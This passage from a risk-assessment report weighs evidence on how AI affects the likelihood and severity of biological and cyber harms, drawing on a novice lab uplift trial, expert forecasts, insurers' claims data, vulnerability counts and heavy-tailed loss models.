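But the evidence for the CB-2 decisions is thin. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold. But it notes that the decision relied on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but asks what score would have changed it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden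 jump in advance. It is fair to ask for a score, because if nobody states one beforehand, a series of modest improvements can cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives no level for biology, though it puts the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best experimental evidence on the lower threshold comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The participants worked on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

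The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but it fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further before failing. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded.

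So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but there may have been no benefit, and a fivefold benefit from those models looks very unlikely.

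The trial estimated one factor in the four-factor formula for yearly loss, the chance of success. It did not measure how many people would try, how often, or how much damage they would do.

### Practical skill and materials

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, because an attacker also needs manual skill, equipment and materials, which a chatbot does not supply. The trial supports this view. More than nine in ten participants failed even though the organisers had provided the laboratory and the supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows manual technique better than text does. The AI users also found the models less helpful as the weeks passed. A real attacker would face harder conditions, because the trial simplified some of the work and did not require participants to acquire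 materials or set up a laboratory.

However, more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, a task researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Tacit skill may be a weaker barrier than the sceptics suppose, at least for some steps.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and novices are getting more practice at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The sceptics' case is strong for summer 2025, but nobody has yet run a trial of this size with the 2026 models, so how far that case still holds is a matter of judgement.

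The argument also has little bearing on the higher threshold, because a trained scientist or a state programme already has skill and materials. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which Anthropic thinks frontier AI could speed up. The known cases of worrying use fit this concern better than the concern about lone amateurs. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. Research that could support a weapon does not prove that anyone meant to build one, and five cases that one company chose to publish cannot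 show how common the problem is.

### Forecasts with a fixed death toll

Forecasters have tried to estimate how AI capabilities affect the probability of harm. For the 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material was mandatory.

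The fivefold rise is a rise in likelihood, because forecasters estimated only the chance of an epidemic passing a fixed death toll. The minimum levels of harm in company policies have the same limitation. A forecaster who expected AI to make these epidemics five times as deadly but no more common would still answer 0.3%, unless smaller outbreaks also grew past 100,000 deaths. The study is evidence that experts expect AI to make large epidemics more likely, but it can't be evidence that severity would stay the same.

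*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts probability into expected deaths. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a dangerous pathogen and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the paper equates to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-point rise gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If that average is the same before and after, the entire increase comes from likelihood. The estimate of additional deaths then depends as much on the assumed toll per epidemic as on how much AI raises the chance of one.

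Asking forecasters about more than one size of disaster would help separate likelihood from severity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament whose organisers asked about both catastrophe and human extinction from pathogens. Each answer gives a point on the exceedance curve. If forecasters thought a new AI model would double the chance of a catastrophe but multiply the chance of extinction by ten, their answers would imply that catastrophes had become more severe as well as more likely.

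In a newer survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the laboratory trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate. After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, and it included both deliberate and accidental releases.

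The forecasters then imagined repeats of the trial with newer models:

| Imagined success rate in the AI group | Median yearly risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Risk rises more slowly than novices' success. Both increases are roughly what we would expect if a third of the original 0.3% risk grew in proportion to that success and the rest stayed the same. With a fivefold rise in success, that third grows from 0.1% to 0.5%, and adding the unchanged 0.2% gives 0.7%. With a tenfold rise, the total is 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but it makes sense that much of the risk would come from accidents and people who are already skilled.

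Together, the two surveys give reason to discount the jump to 1.5%. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not beat the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but it had already done so. The later group answered after AI had passed that test, yet still gave 0.3%. The samples and questions differ, so the comparison is loose. One plausible reason the forecast stayed low is that, in the trial, high test scores did not carry over to laboratory work. None of these medians should be treated as precise. In Parry and colleagues' first round, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

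### Why the two halves overlap

In a hypothetical example, the world has one biological attack every ten years, killing 1,000 people on average, and AI then enables novices to carry out nine more per decade that kill ten people each. Attacks become ten times as frequent, and the average toll falls from 1,000 to 109. Expected deaths rise by only 9%, from 100 a year to 109. An assessor who looked only at frequency would report a large increase in risk, one who looked only at average severity would report a decrease, and a forecaster asked about attacks that kill 100,000 people would report no change.

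Novices might not limit themselves to small attacks, however. Few people have the skill to cause an epidemic and few want to, so very few have had both the skill and the motive. If one person in 10 million would attempt mass murder with a pathogen given the means (again an invented figure), a pool of 50,000 specialists would contain 0.005 such people on average, while a pool of 20 million people with basic technical training would contain two. The newcomers who matter most want to kill as many people as possible, so they would choose the deadliest known threat within reach. Wider access could then raise the average damage per attack as well as the number of attacks, even without any novel weapon.

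Preparedness affects severity directly. Early detection and stockpiled vaccines may not stop an attack, but they can reduce how many people it kills. They work best against threats that health agencies have already planned for, so a novel threat is dangerous partly because it gets around existing preparations. In a forecast of the probability that an outbreak kills at least 100,000 people, better preparedness would again appear as lower likelihood instead of lower severity, because some outbreaks would end below that threshold.

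Likelihood can also change without any capability gain. Anthropic's assessment of the risk from known weapons was worse in August 2026 than in February because of a gap in safeguards. Its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months in a system that contractors used for 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Safeguards can also lower likelihood without changing capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, with strong biology safeguards on the public version and vetted access to the other.

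## What insurance claims and incidents show about frequency and loss size

Insurers record likelihood and impact, which forecasters have to estimate. They publish likelihood as claims frequency (the number of claims per policy in a year) and impact as the average cost of a claim. An insurer with many thousands of customers can therefore see whether cyber claims have become more common, more costly or both, at least among the firms it covers.

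### Coalition's claims in 2025

Coalition is an insurer that also sells security services. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policyholders in calendar year 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the expected losses in the last column follow:

| Type of claim | Claims per 100 policies (change from 2024) | Average loss (change) | Expected loss per policy (change) |
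|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 0.47 (+15%) | $27,000 (−28%) | $127 (−17%) |
| Funds transfer fraud | 0.42 (−18%) | $141,000 (−14%) | $592 (−29%) |
| Ransomware | 0.32 (flat) | $262,000 (−19%) | $838 (−19%) |
| All claims | 1.54 (+3%) | $116,000 (−19%) | $1,786 (−17%) |

In business email compromise, a criminal gets into a company's email account. In funds transfer fraud, a criminal tricks a company or its bank into sending money. Across all claims, frequency rose 3% and the average loss fell 19%, so expected loss per policy fell by about 17% (1.03 × 0.81 = 0.83).

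Email compromise was the most common claim but made up 7% of expected loss, while ransomware made up 47%. If AI doubled the frequency of email compromise and changed nothing else, expected loss per policy would rise by $127. The indirect effect could be larger, because 52% of transfer frauds began with a compromised mailbox, and those frauds cost $112,000 on average. Counting email compromise and transfer fraud together removes most of the apparent trend in frequency, since their combined rate was 0.89 claims per 100 policies, slightly below the 0.92 implied for 2024.

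Ransomware crews raised their average demand by 47% to more than $1 million, but 86% of victims refused to pay, and those who paid gave $355,000 on average. Averaged over all ransomware claims, ransom payments were about $50,000 each. The SaferAI team had assumed $165,000 per victim for smaller firms. It had also assumed $0.8 million in total damage, compared with $262,000 in Coalition's data. Insured losses leave out some costs, but the gap suggests that the team's baseline for damage was high. The 2% yearly chance and $1 million loss in the invented sector are also well above Coalition's ransomware figures.

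Coalition credits better security and faster incident response for the lower losses. It sells both, and the published figures do not compare its policyholders with similar firms that lacked those services.

### How late claims could erase the fall

Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* originally put the average loss for 2024 at $115,000. A 19% fall to $116,000 implies that the 2024 average is now about $143,000. Coalition may have changed its definition, or the 2024 claims may have grown as lawsuits and repairs continued.

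If late costs explain the difference, the 2025 average will probably grow too. A similar increase of about 25% would raise it to $144,000 and eliminate the fall. When the first figures published for each year are compared, the average loss rose by 1%, and expected loss per policy rose by about 4% instead of falling by 17%. Email compromise losses still fell by 23% on this basis, from the $35,000 Coalition first reported for 2024 to $27,000.

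### Email compromise since late 2025

Email compromise is the claims type with the best evidence of an AI effect. Woods (2026), in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime*, writes that the frequency of these claims at Coalition rose 30% in late 2025 and kept rising into 2026. Overall claims frequency was relatively stable from 2022 through 2025. Coalition's *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports the increase, using claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to separate the areas where AI has driven spikes from those where it hasn't yet.

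Woods attributes part of the increase to automation. Criminals used to write phishing messages, steal passwords and search mailboxes for valuable information largely by hand, and AI can increasingly do this work. Automation should raise the number of attempts per attacker, the factor that SaferAI's simulated experts never ranked first. But claims data include only successful attacks, so more convincing messages could produce the same increase without any extra attempts.

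EvilTokens, one of Woods's examples, is an AI-enabled phishing service that criminals can rent. It emerged in February 2026, so it may have contributed to this year's claims but can't explain the rise in late 2025. Woods also describes an employee who sent $190,000 to Hong Kong after a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive. That claim shows that criminals use deepfakes successfully, but not how often.

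Email fraud is a much larger source of losses in the FBI's records than in those of the insurer Coalition. Insurance Business' *Business email fraud drives bulk of US cybercrime losses* (2026) reports that email compromise cost over seven times as much in 2025 as ransomware, data breaches and intellectual property theft combined. Among Coalition's policyholders, email compromise and transfer fraud together cost less than ransomware. The records probably differ partly because victims who report ransomware to the FBI leave out much of the cost of recovery and lost business, which an insurer has to pay. An assessor who expects AI to help mainly with email fraud will therefore forecast a large increase in total losses if they use the FBI's records and a modest one if they use Coalition's.

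The overall trends differ too. Rosanes (2026), in *US cybercrime losses hit $21bn as SMB coverage gap persists*, reports that FBI-recorded losses rose 26%, to $21 billion. Both trends can be accurate because the FBI also receives reports from individuals and uninsured firms.

### Chubb's results by company size

Chubb, a larger insurer, publishes frequency and severity separately for small, medium-sized and large companies. The figures below come from Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), with the change in expected loss calculated from them:

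| Companies | Claims per 100 policies, 2024 to 2025 | Average claim, 2024 to 2025 | Change in expected loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, small | 1.21 to 1.39 | $215,000 to $142,000 | −24% |
| US, medium | 6.02 to 5.22 | $619,000 to $759,000 | +6% |
| US, large | 15.16 to 9.95 | $2.2 million to $4.4 million | +31% |
| Europe and UK, small | 0.85 to 1.58 | $51,000 to $83,000 | +201% |
| Europe and UK, medium | 1.98 to 1.51 | $238,000 to $319,000 | +2% |
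| Europe and UK, large | 2.31 to 1.75 | $1.1 million to $2.2 million | +50% |

Small American firms had more frequent but cheaper claims, matching Coalition's pattern. Medium-sized and large companies had fewer but more expensive claims, while both frequency and severity rose for small European firms. A global improvement in AI models cannot by itself explain why severity fell for small American firms but rose for small European ones.

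Chubb gives other reasons for the rising severity in the US, including the cost of business interruption and of lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. Litigation also explains much of the gap between American and European losses. An assessor who attributed the whole increase in average loss to more capable attackers would overstate the effect of AI, because some of the increase comes from litigation.

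Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that AI has helped both attackers and defenders. Attacks have become faster and wider in scope, but companies also detect problems sooner, which Chubb believes has contributed to fewer claims. The figures for medium-sized and large companies are consistent with this, but Chubb does not measure how much AI contributed in either direction. Chubb also offers its policyholders an AI-enabled email security tool, so it benefits if they believe such tools work.

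The large-company figures are the least stable. In the US, their frequency rose from 9.4 claims per 100 policies in 2023 to 15.16 in 2024, then fell to 9.95 in 2025, mostly reversing the previous year's spike. A few very expensive claims could also double the average for such a small group. For Europe, the definition of "small" is uncertain because one Chubb publication puts the upper limit at $10 million in revenue and another puts it at $99 million, although both give identical claims figures.

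### What the averages miss

Policyholders are not a random sample of firms. Much of Coalition's business is with smaller companies, and firms with over $100 million in revenue claim almost five times as often as those with under $25 million. Insurers also require security measures before they offer cover. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that insurers are leaving, repricing or tightening terms in unprofitable parts of the market. If an insurer drops its riskiest customers, its claims frequency can stay flat while attacks on firms in general increase.

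A falling average also says little about the tail. Suppose that AI changes the invented sector's original 20 attacks a year as follows:

| Loss from one attack (invented) | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 16 | 32 |
| $2 million | 3 | 3 |
| $10 million | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average loss | $1 million | $795,000 |
| Total yearly loss | $20 million | $29 million |

The average loss falls by 21%, about as much as in Coalition's data, because attacks that cause small losses now make up more of the total. Yet a firm's chance of a $10 million loss has risen by half. To see that rise, a real insurer would need the number of claims in each size band. Coalition's average fell within all three main types of claim, so a shift between those types explains little of its 19% drop, but attacks that cause small losses could have become more common within a type.

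The largest losses can also fall mostly outside insurers' records. The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion), according to Chubb. That is about 14 times the yearly losses of all Coalition's policyholders, assuming 100,000 policies with an average yearly loss of $1,786 each. Dyson (2026) reports that some of the high-profile victims of 2025 had little or no cyber insurance, which is one reason those attacks did not push up insurance prices.

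AI's role in a claim is even harder to identify. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, in the insurer Allianz's data, businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it is not among the top 20 causes of claims. Allianz says this is because most insurers have no way to track AI's role and file such losses under cyber, product liability or other headings. Michael Daum, who runs Allianz's new centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but missing records are equally consistent with a small problem, and an insurer with a new AI centre has a reason to expect a large one.

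AI can increase the damage from a cyber incident without helping attackers, as in a kind of loss Allianz describes. A cyber-related outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform, where it ran AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. The retailer's distribution centres went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Daum thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage itself. Tests of what a new model can do for criminals would miss this increase in damage per event, because it comes from the victim's own use of AI.

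Totals for AI crime need similar care. Hinton cites an FBI figure of $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025, about 4% of the $21 billion total. Some of those frauds would have happened without AI, and the figure leaves out frauds whose victims didn't know the criminal had used it, so AI's true effect could be smaller or larger. The security company CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". That count can grow because existing criminals start using AI, even if they attack no more often than before.

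### More recorded flaws and a steady exploited share

The number of known software flaws shows how a constant rate can hide a growing count. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI, and finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of them. At that share:

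2025: 48,150 × 1.4% ≈ 670 exploited flaws

2026 to mid-November: 97,664 × 1.4% ≈ 1,370 exploited flaws

The second result is close to the 1,363 flaws VulnCheck lists. An assessor who assumed that an unchanged share meant an unchanged likelihood would have missed that the number of flaws attackers use had doubled.

However, direct counts suggest a smaller increase. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, shows 674 new entries in the first eight months of 2026 and 852 in all of 2025, an annualized rise of about 19%. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the same eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*), an annualized rise of about 67%.

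The scoreboard does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations can now issue the identifiers that put a flaw on record, so the published total would have grown somewhat even without AI. The number of exploited flaws also depends on the catalogue used. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how attackers used eight flaws in a medical records program against decoy systems that VulnCheck had set up. None was in the US government's catalogue, but VulnCheck had added all eight to its own catalogue, which also helps advertise the exploitation data it sells.

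So far AI seems to have helped people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them, according to a VulnCheck researcher cited in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But attackers have become faster. The median time between a vulnerability's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen. A firm that takes 100 days to install a fix is therefore now slower than the typical attacker, which it wasn't in 2025.

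None of these numbers is a count of successful attacks or losses. Criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. At Chubb, the share of claims that began with a severe software flaw fell from nearly 22% in 2022 to about 9% in 2025. Chubb links the fall to its programme of warning customers about dangerous flaws. The 2025 figure predates this year's surge, so it cannot show whether the extra flaws have led to more claims.

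### What insurers' falling prices mean

Cyber insurance has mostly become cheaper, though it should be getting more expensive if AI has made cyberattacks much more dangerous. International prices have fallen 43% since late 2023, according to *Cyber market approaching critical turning point in 2026, DUAL warns* (Araullo). In October 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) contrasted the continuing fall with a warning from Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan. A tenfold rise in expected loss would take Coalition's figure from about $1,800 to $18,000 per policy, and the published claims show nothing like that. Dimon's claim may still describe what attackers could do to a large bank.

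Insurers and brokers told Dyson that prices still cover the risk. Serena France-Hayhurst of the broker Marsh called British claims "relatively benign", and Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel said the market had not yet seen many of the mass claims that people fear from AI agents. In *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026), Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer Everest, argues that the alarming demonstrations of Anthropic's Mythos model involved targets without defences, and that defenders hold "a lot more of the cards". He expects phishing to get a little easier but considers an AI-enabled shutdown of a major cloud provider very unlikely.

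Intelligent Insurer's *Mythos fears are misplaced* quotes a cyber expert with a similar view, that "AI moved the floor, not the ceiling". In risk-matrix terms, this means AI raises the likelihood of attacks by people with little skill but not the severity of the worst attacks. This gives insurers no reason to keep cutting prices.

The underwriter DUAL warns that wider exposure and a more threatening environment are pushing the cyber insurance market towards a turning point. S&P Global Ratings considers gradual price rises more likely, but thinks continued underpricing could lead to several years of losses. By September, Snape (2026), in *Cyber rates keep falling*, found that claims were taking a growing share of US premiums, and David Warr of the insurer QBE told Dyson that claims were definitely becoming more frequent. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's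 Glass Jaw* suggests that actuaries revisit their frequency assumptions, including those in catastrophe models.

People on both sides have money at stake. Brokers and insurers sell more cover if customers and investors think the market is sound, and an underwriter that says prices are too low would profit if they rose. JPMorgan was already a partner of Anthropic in May when Dimon called cyber the bank's biggest risk, according to Fortune (2026).

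Insurance prices alone are weak evidence about risk, because they also depend on competition. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums, pays $30 in claims and spends $20 on running the business. If competition forces its premiums down by 43% while the risk stays the same, it still collects $57 against costs of $50. Claims could even rise by a fifth and the insurer would still make a profit. Prices were high after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021, and S&P Global Ratings attributes their later decline to intense competition and plentiful capital.

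Current prices also mainly reflect what insurers expect over the next year, because most policies last that long. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* examines how wrong an insurer could be within those 12 months. An insurer that expects more dangerous AI models in 2028 can charge a low price now and raise it at renewal. Low prices are therefore some evidence that insurers do not expect routine claims to rise sharply within the year. They are much weaker evidence about rare losses, because insurers pass much of that risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure them.

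## How automation could change the distribution of losses

Cyber losses are usually heavy-tailed, so a few very large losses can make up most of the total, and changes in these large losses are hard to see in the average claim. Automation could increase annual losses by producing more attacks with the same distribution of losses, or by changing that distribution.

### The Pareto form

The simplest formula for a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. If m is the smallest loss and a is a positive number called the tail index, then for any amount x above m:

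chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^a

The index controls how quickly large losses become rare. Multiplying x by ten makes a loss above it 10^a times rarer, which is about 32 times if a is 1.5 but only 5 times if a is 0.7. A lower index therefore means a heavier tail. The average is:

average loss = am/(a − 1), if a is above 1

If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite. No victim can lose an infinite amount, so in practice the average depends on the largest possible loss. Suppose m is $333,000. If a is 1.5, raising the maximum possible loss from $1 billion to $10 billion raises the average by less than 1%. If a is 0.9, the same change raises it by over 40%, from $4.4 million to $6.3 million, so an analyst can't work out the expected loss from records of ordinary attacks.

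A Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 and m = $333,000 can replace the three loss sizes used earlier for the invented sector of 1,000 firms. The average loss is still $1 million, and half of all attacks cost less than about $530,000. Only one attack in 165 costs more than $10 million, but those attacks make up 18% of the expected loss.

### Values fitted to real breaches and losses

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) was one of the first studies to fit this formula to cyber incidents. It covered 956 events from 2000 to 2008, mostly in the United States, and measured their size by the number of people whose personal data was stolen. For events with more than about 70,000 victims, it estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index was about the same for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

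Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, studied 2,253 American breaches between 2005 and 2015 and reached a different conclusion. They tried more than 20 distributions, and only the log-normal fitted the full range of sizes. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Large events are still common, but the average is always finite.

The two results conflict less than they seem. Maillart and Sornette fitted only the large events, and Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier power law is indistinguishable from the tail of their own log-normal curve. The choice between the two curves matters mainly for losses larger than any on record. For example, a log-normal curve can match the invented sector's Pareto curve on both the median loss and the chance of a loss above $10 million, but the Pareto curve still makes a loss above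 $100 million about 50 times as likely.

The number of records stolen is also an imperfect measure of money lost. Edwards and colleagues cite a model in which a breach's cost grows with the number of records raised to the power 0.76, so a breach of ten times as many records costs less than six times as much. Under that model, an index of 0.7 for records becomes 0.7/0.76, or about 0.92, for dollars.

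Direct estimates from financial losses are close to that figure. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, Eling and Wirfs (2019) extracted cyber incidents from a database of companies' operational losses and separated "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". Their method, outlined earlier in *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (2015), fits an ordinary loss distribution below a threshold and a generalized Pareto distribution above it. When the tail is heavy, the generalized Pareto distribution approaches the simple formula at very large losses.

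Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated the index for malicious incidents from two databases, Advisen and SAS:

| Study | Events | Measure of size | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Thefts of personal data, 2000–2008 | People affected | 0.7 (± 0.1) |
| Edwards and colleagues | US data breaches, 2005–2015 | Records exposed | None (log-normal) |
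| Eling and colleagues, Advisen data | Malicious incidents, 87 largest losses | Dollars | 0.90 (95% interval 0.63 to 1.17) |
| Eling and colleagues, SAS data | Malicious incidents, 67 largest losses | Dollars | 0.97 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.29) |

Both intervals for dollars include 1, so we can't tell from these data whether the average loss is finite. Other researchers disagree about this. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) used losses from 2008 to 2020 and concluded that the average was infinite, but *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) concluded that it was finite, a condition its authors consider necessary for cyber risk to be insurable.

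The dollar estimates rest on a small part of the record. Advisen listed over 53,000 malicious incidents but recorded a financial loss for fewer than 5%. Eling and colleagues looked for selection bias by comparing incidents before and after American states made firms disclose breaches, and found no clear pattern. That is reassuring, but the test covered only personal data in the United States.

The invented sector's index of 1.5 gives it a lighter tail than any of these estimates. That is reasonable for a group of similar firms, because part of the tail in real data comes from differences in size between victims. Maillart and Sornette found that the size of the largest thefts grew with the number of employees raised to the power 1.3, so an organisation ten times as large could lose about 20 times as many records.

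### Three changes to the invented sector

Suppose the sector starts with 20 successful attacks a year, all independent of one another. AI could then change the sector's losses in three ways. In the first, the number of attacks rises to 90, as in the earlier example, and the severity distribution stays the same. In the second, there are still 20 attacks, but every loss doubles. In the third, the number of attacks stays at 20 and the smallest loss is unchanged, but the index falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

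| Invented sector | Before | Case 1: 90 attacks | Case 2: losses double | Case 3: heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $0.53 million | $0.53 million | $1.06 million | $0.57 million |
| Average loss | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | $1.44 million |
| Expected yearly total | $20 million | $90 million | $40 million | $29 million |
| Typical largest loss of the year | $3.1 million | $8.5 million | $6.3 million | $4.4 million |
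| Yearly chance of a loss above $10 million | 11% | 42% | 29% | 21% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $100 million | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The chance that any one attack costs more than $10 million is (0.333/10)^1.5, or 0.61%. Twenty attacks a year therefore produce an average of 0.12 such losses, and 90 attacks produce 0.55. If the number of attacks varies randomly around its average, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11% with an average of 20 attacks and 1 − e^(−0.55) ≈ 42% with an average of 90.

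The typical largest loss is the amount that the year's worst attack has an even chance of exceeding. With n attacks a year, it equals m × (n/0.69)^(1/a), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. It therefore grows as n^(1/a), so when a is 1.5, 4.5 times as many attacks make it about 2.7 times as large. An assessor who compared only the worst attack from each year would record a large increase in impact, even though the number of attacks had risen and the severity distribution had not changed.

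An assessor could not detect the mistake from a list of large losses alone. Multiplying the number of attacks by 4.5 produces exactly the same number of losses above any high threshold as keeping the original 20 attacks and making every loss 2.7 times as large. To distinguish the two cases, the assessor also needs to know how many small losses there were.

If the index, a, is below 1, even the average loss per attack depends on how often attacks occur. Maillart and Sornette showed that total losses then grow as the number of events raised to the power 1/a, because a longer record is more likely to include an enormous event. With an index of 0.7, 4.5 times as many attacks would typically raise the total about 8.6 times. The average recorded loss would almost double, even though the underlying distribution had not changed.

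In the third case, the median rises by only 7% and the average by 44%, but losses above $10 million become twice as frequent and those above $100 million three times as frequent. The multiplier for losses above x is (x/m)^0.2, so it grows with x. Above about $600 million, this slightly heavier tail produces more losses than 4.5 times as many attacks would, if the firms are large enough to lose that much.

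### Which changes appear in the records

The early data looked most like the first case. Maillart and Sornette found that the rate of data theft rose sharply until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of sizes stayed the same throughout. Eling and colleagues found that malicious incidents grew exponentially over about two decades, with no significant change in severity. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in either frequency or size over their ten years, including among breaches of 500,000 records or more.

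More recent records show losses growing as well. For Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), researchers examined about 70,000 American insurance claims, some 38,000 of which had recorded losses:

| Loss per claim | 2019 | 2024 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $60,000 | $110,000 | 1.8 |
| Exceeded by 10% of claims | $435,000 | $1.05 million | 2.4 |
| Exceeded by 2.5% of claims | $2.44 million | $5.14 million | 2.1 |

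This is close to the second case, in which every loss doubles. Consumer prices rose about 23% over the same period, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase. The figures also allow a rough check for a heavier tail. Under the Pareto formula, the loss exceeded by 2.5% of claims should be 4^(1/a) times the loss exceeded by 10%. The ratio was 5.6 in 2019 and 4.9 in 2024, which implies that the index a was about 0.80 and 0.87 respectively. This gives no sign of a heavier tail, though policy limits hide part of the largest losses.

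Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports a much larger increase in losses from publicly known incidents. Adjusted for inflation, the median loss rose 15-fold between 2008 and 2024, from $190,000 to $2.9 million, and the 90th percentile rose almost fivefold, from $6 million to $28.5 million. The 2024 median is about 26 times Verizon's, probably in large part because small losses rarely become public. The median grew faster than the 90th percentile, so the distribution narrowed in relative terms, the opposite of the third case.

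Cyentia Institute and Eling and colleagues used the same commercial database (formerly Advisen, now Zywave), but only Cyentia Institute found a large increase. This is partly because Eling and colleagues' data ended around 2020. They did see malicious losses in that database shift upwards after 2018, but they discounted the shift because the SAS data did not show it and because most of the changes they detected failed a stricter statistical test.

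Trends also differed by type of attack. Cyentia Institute found that the median ransomware loss rose about 20-fold and the 90th percentile more than fivefold. For other intrusions into computer systems, the median doubled, but the 90th percentile fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. A general increase in attackers' abilities would not by itself move the 90th percentiles in opposite directions. Most of this period came before AI models could carry out long attacks on their own, so these figures are more useful as a baseline for measuring AI's effect than as evidence of it.

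### How automation could make losses larger

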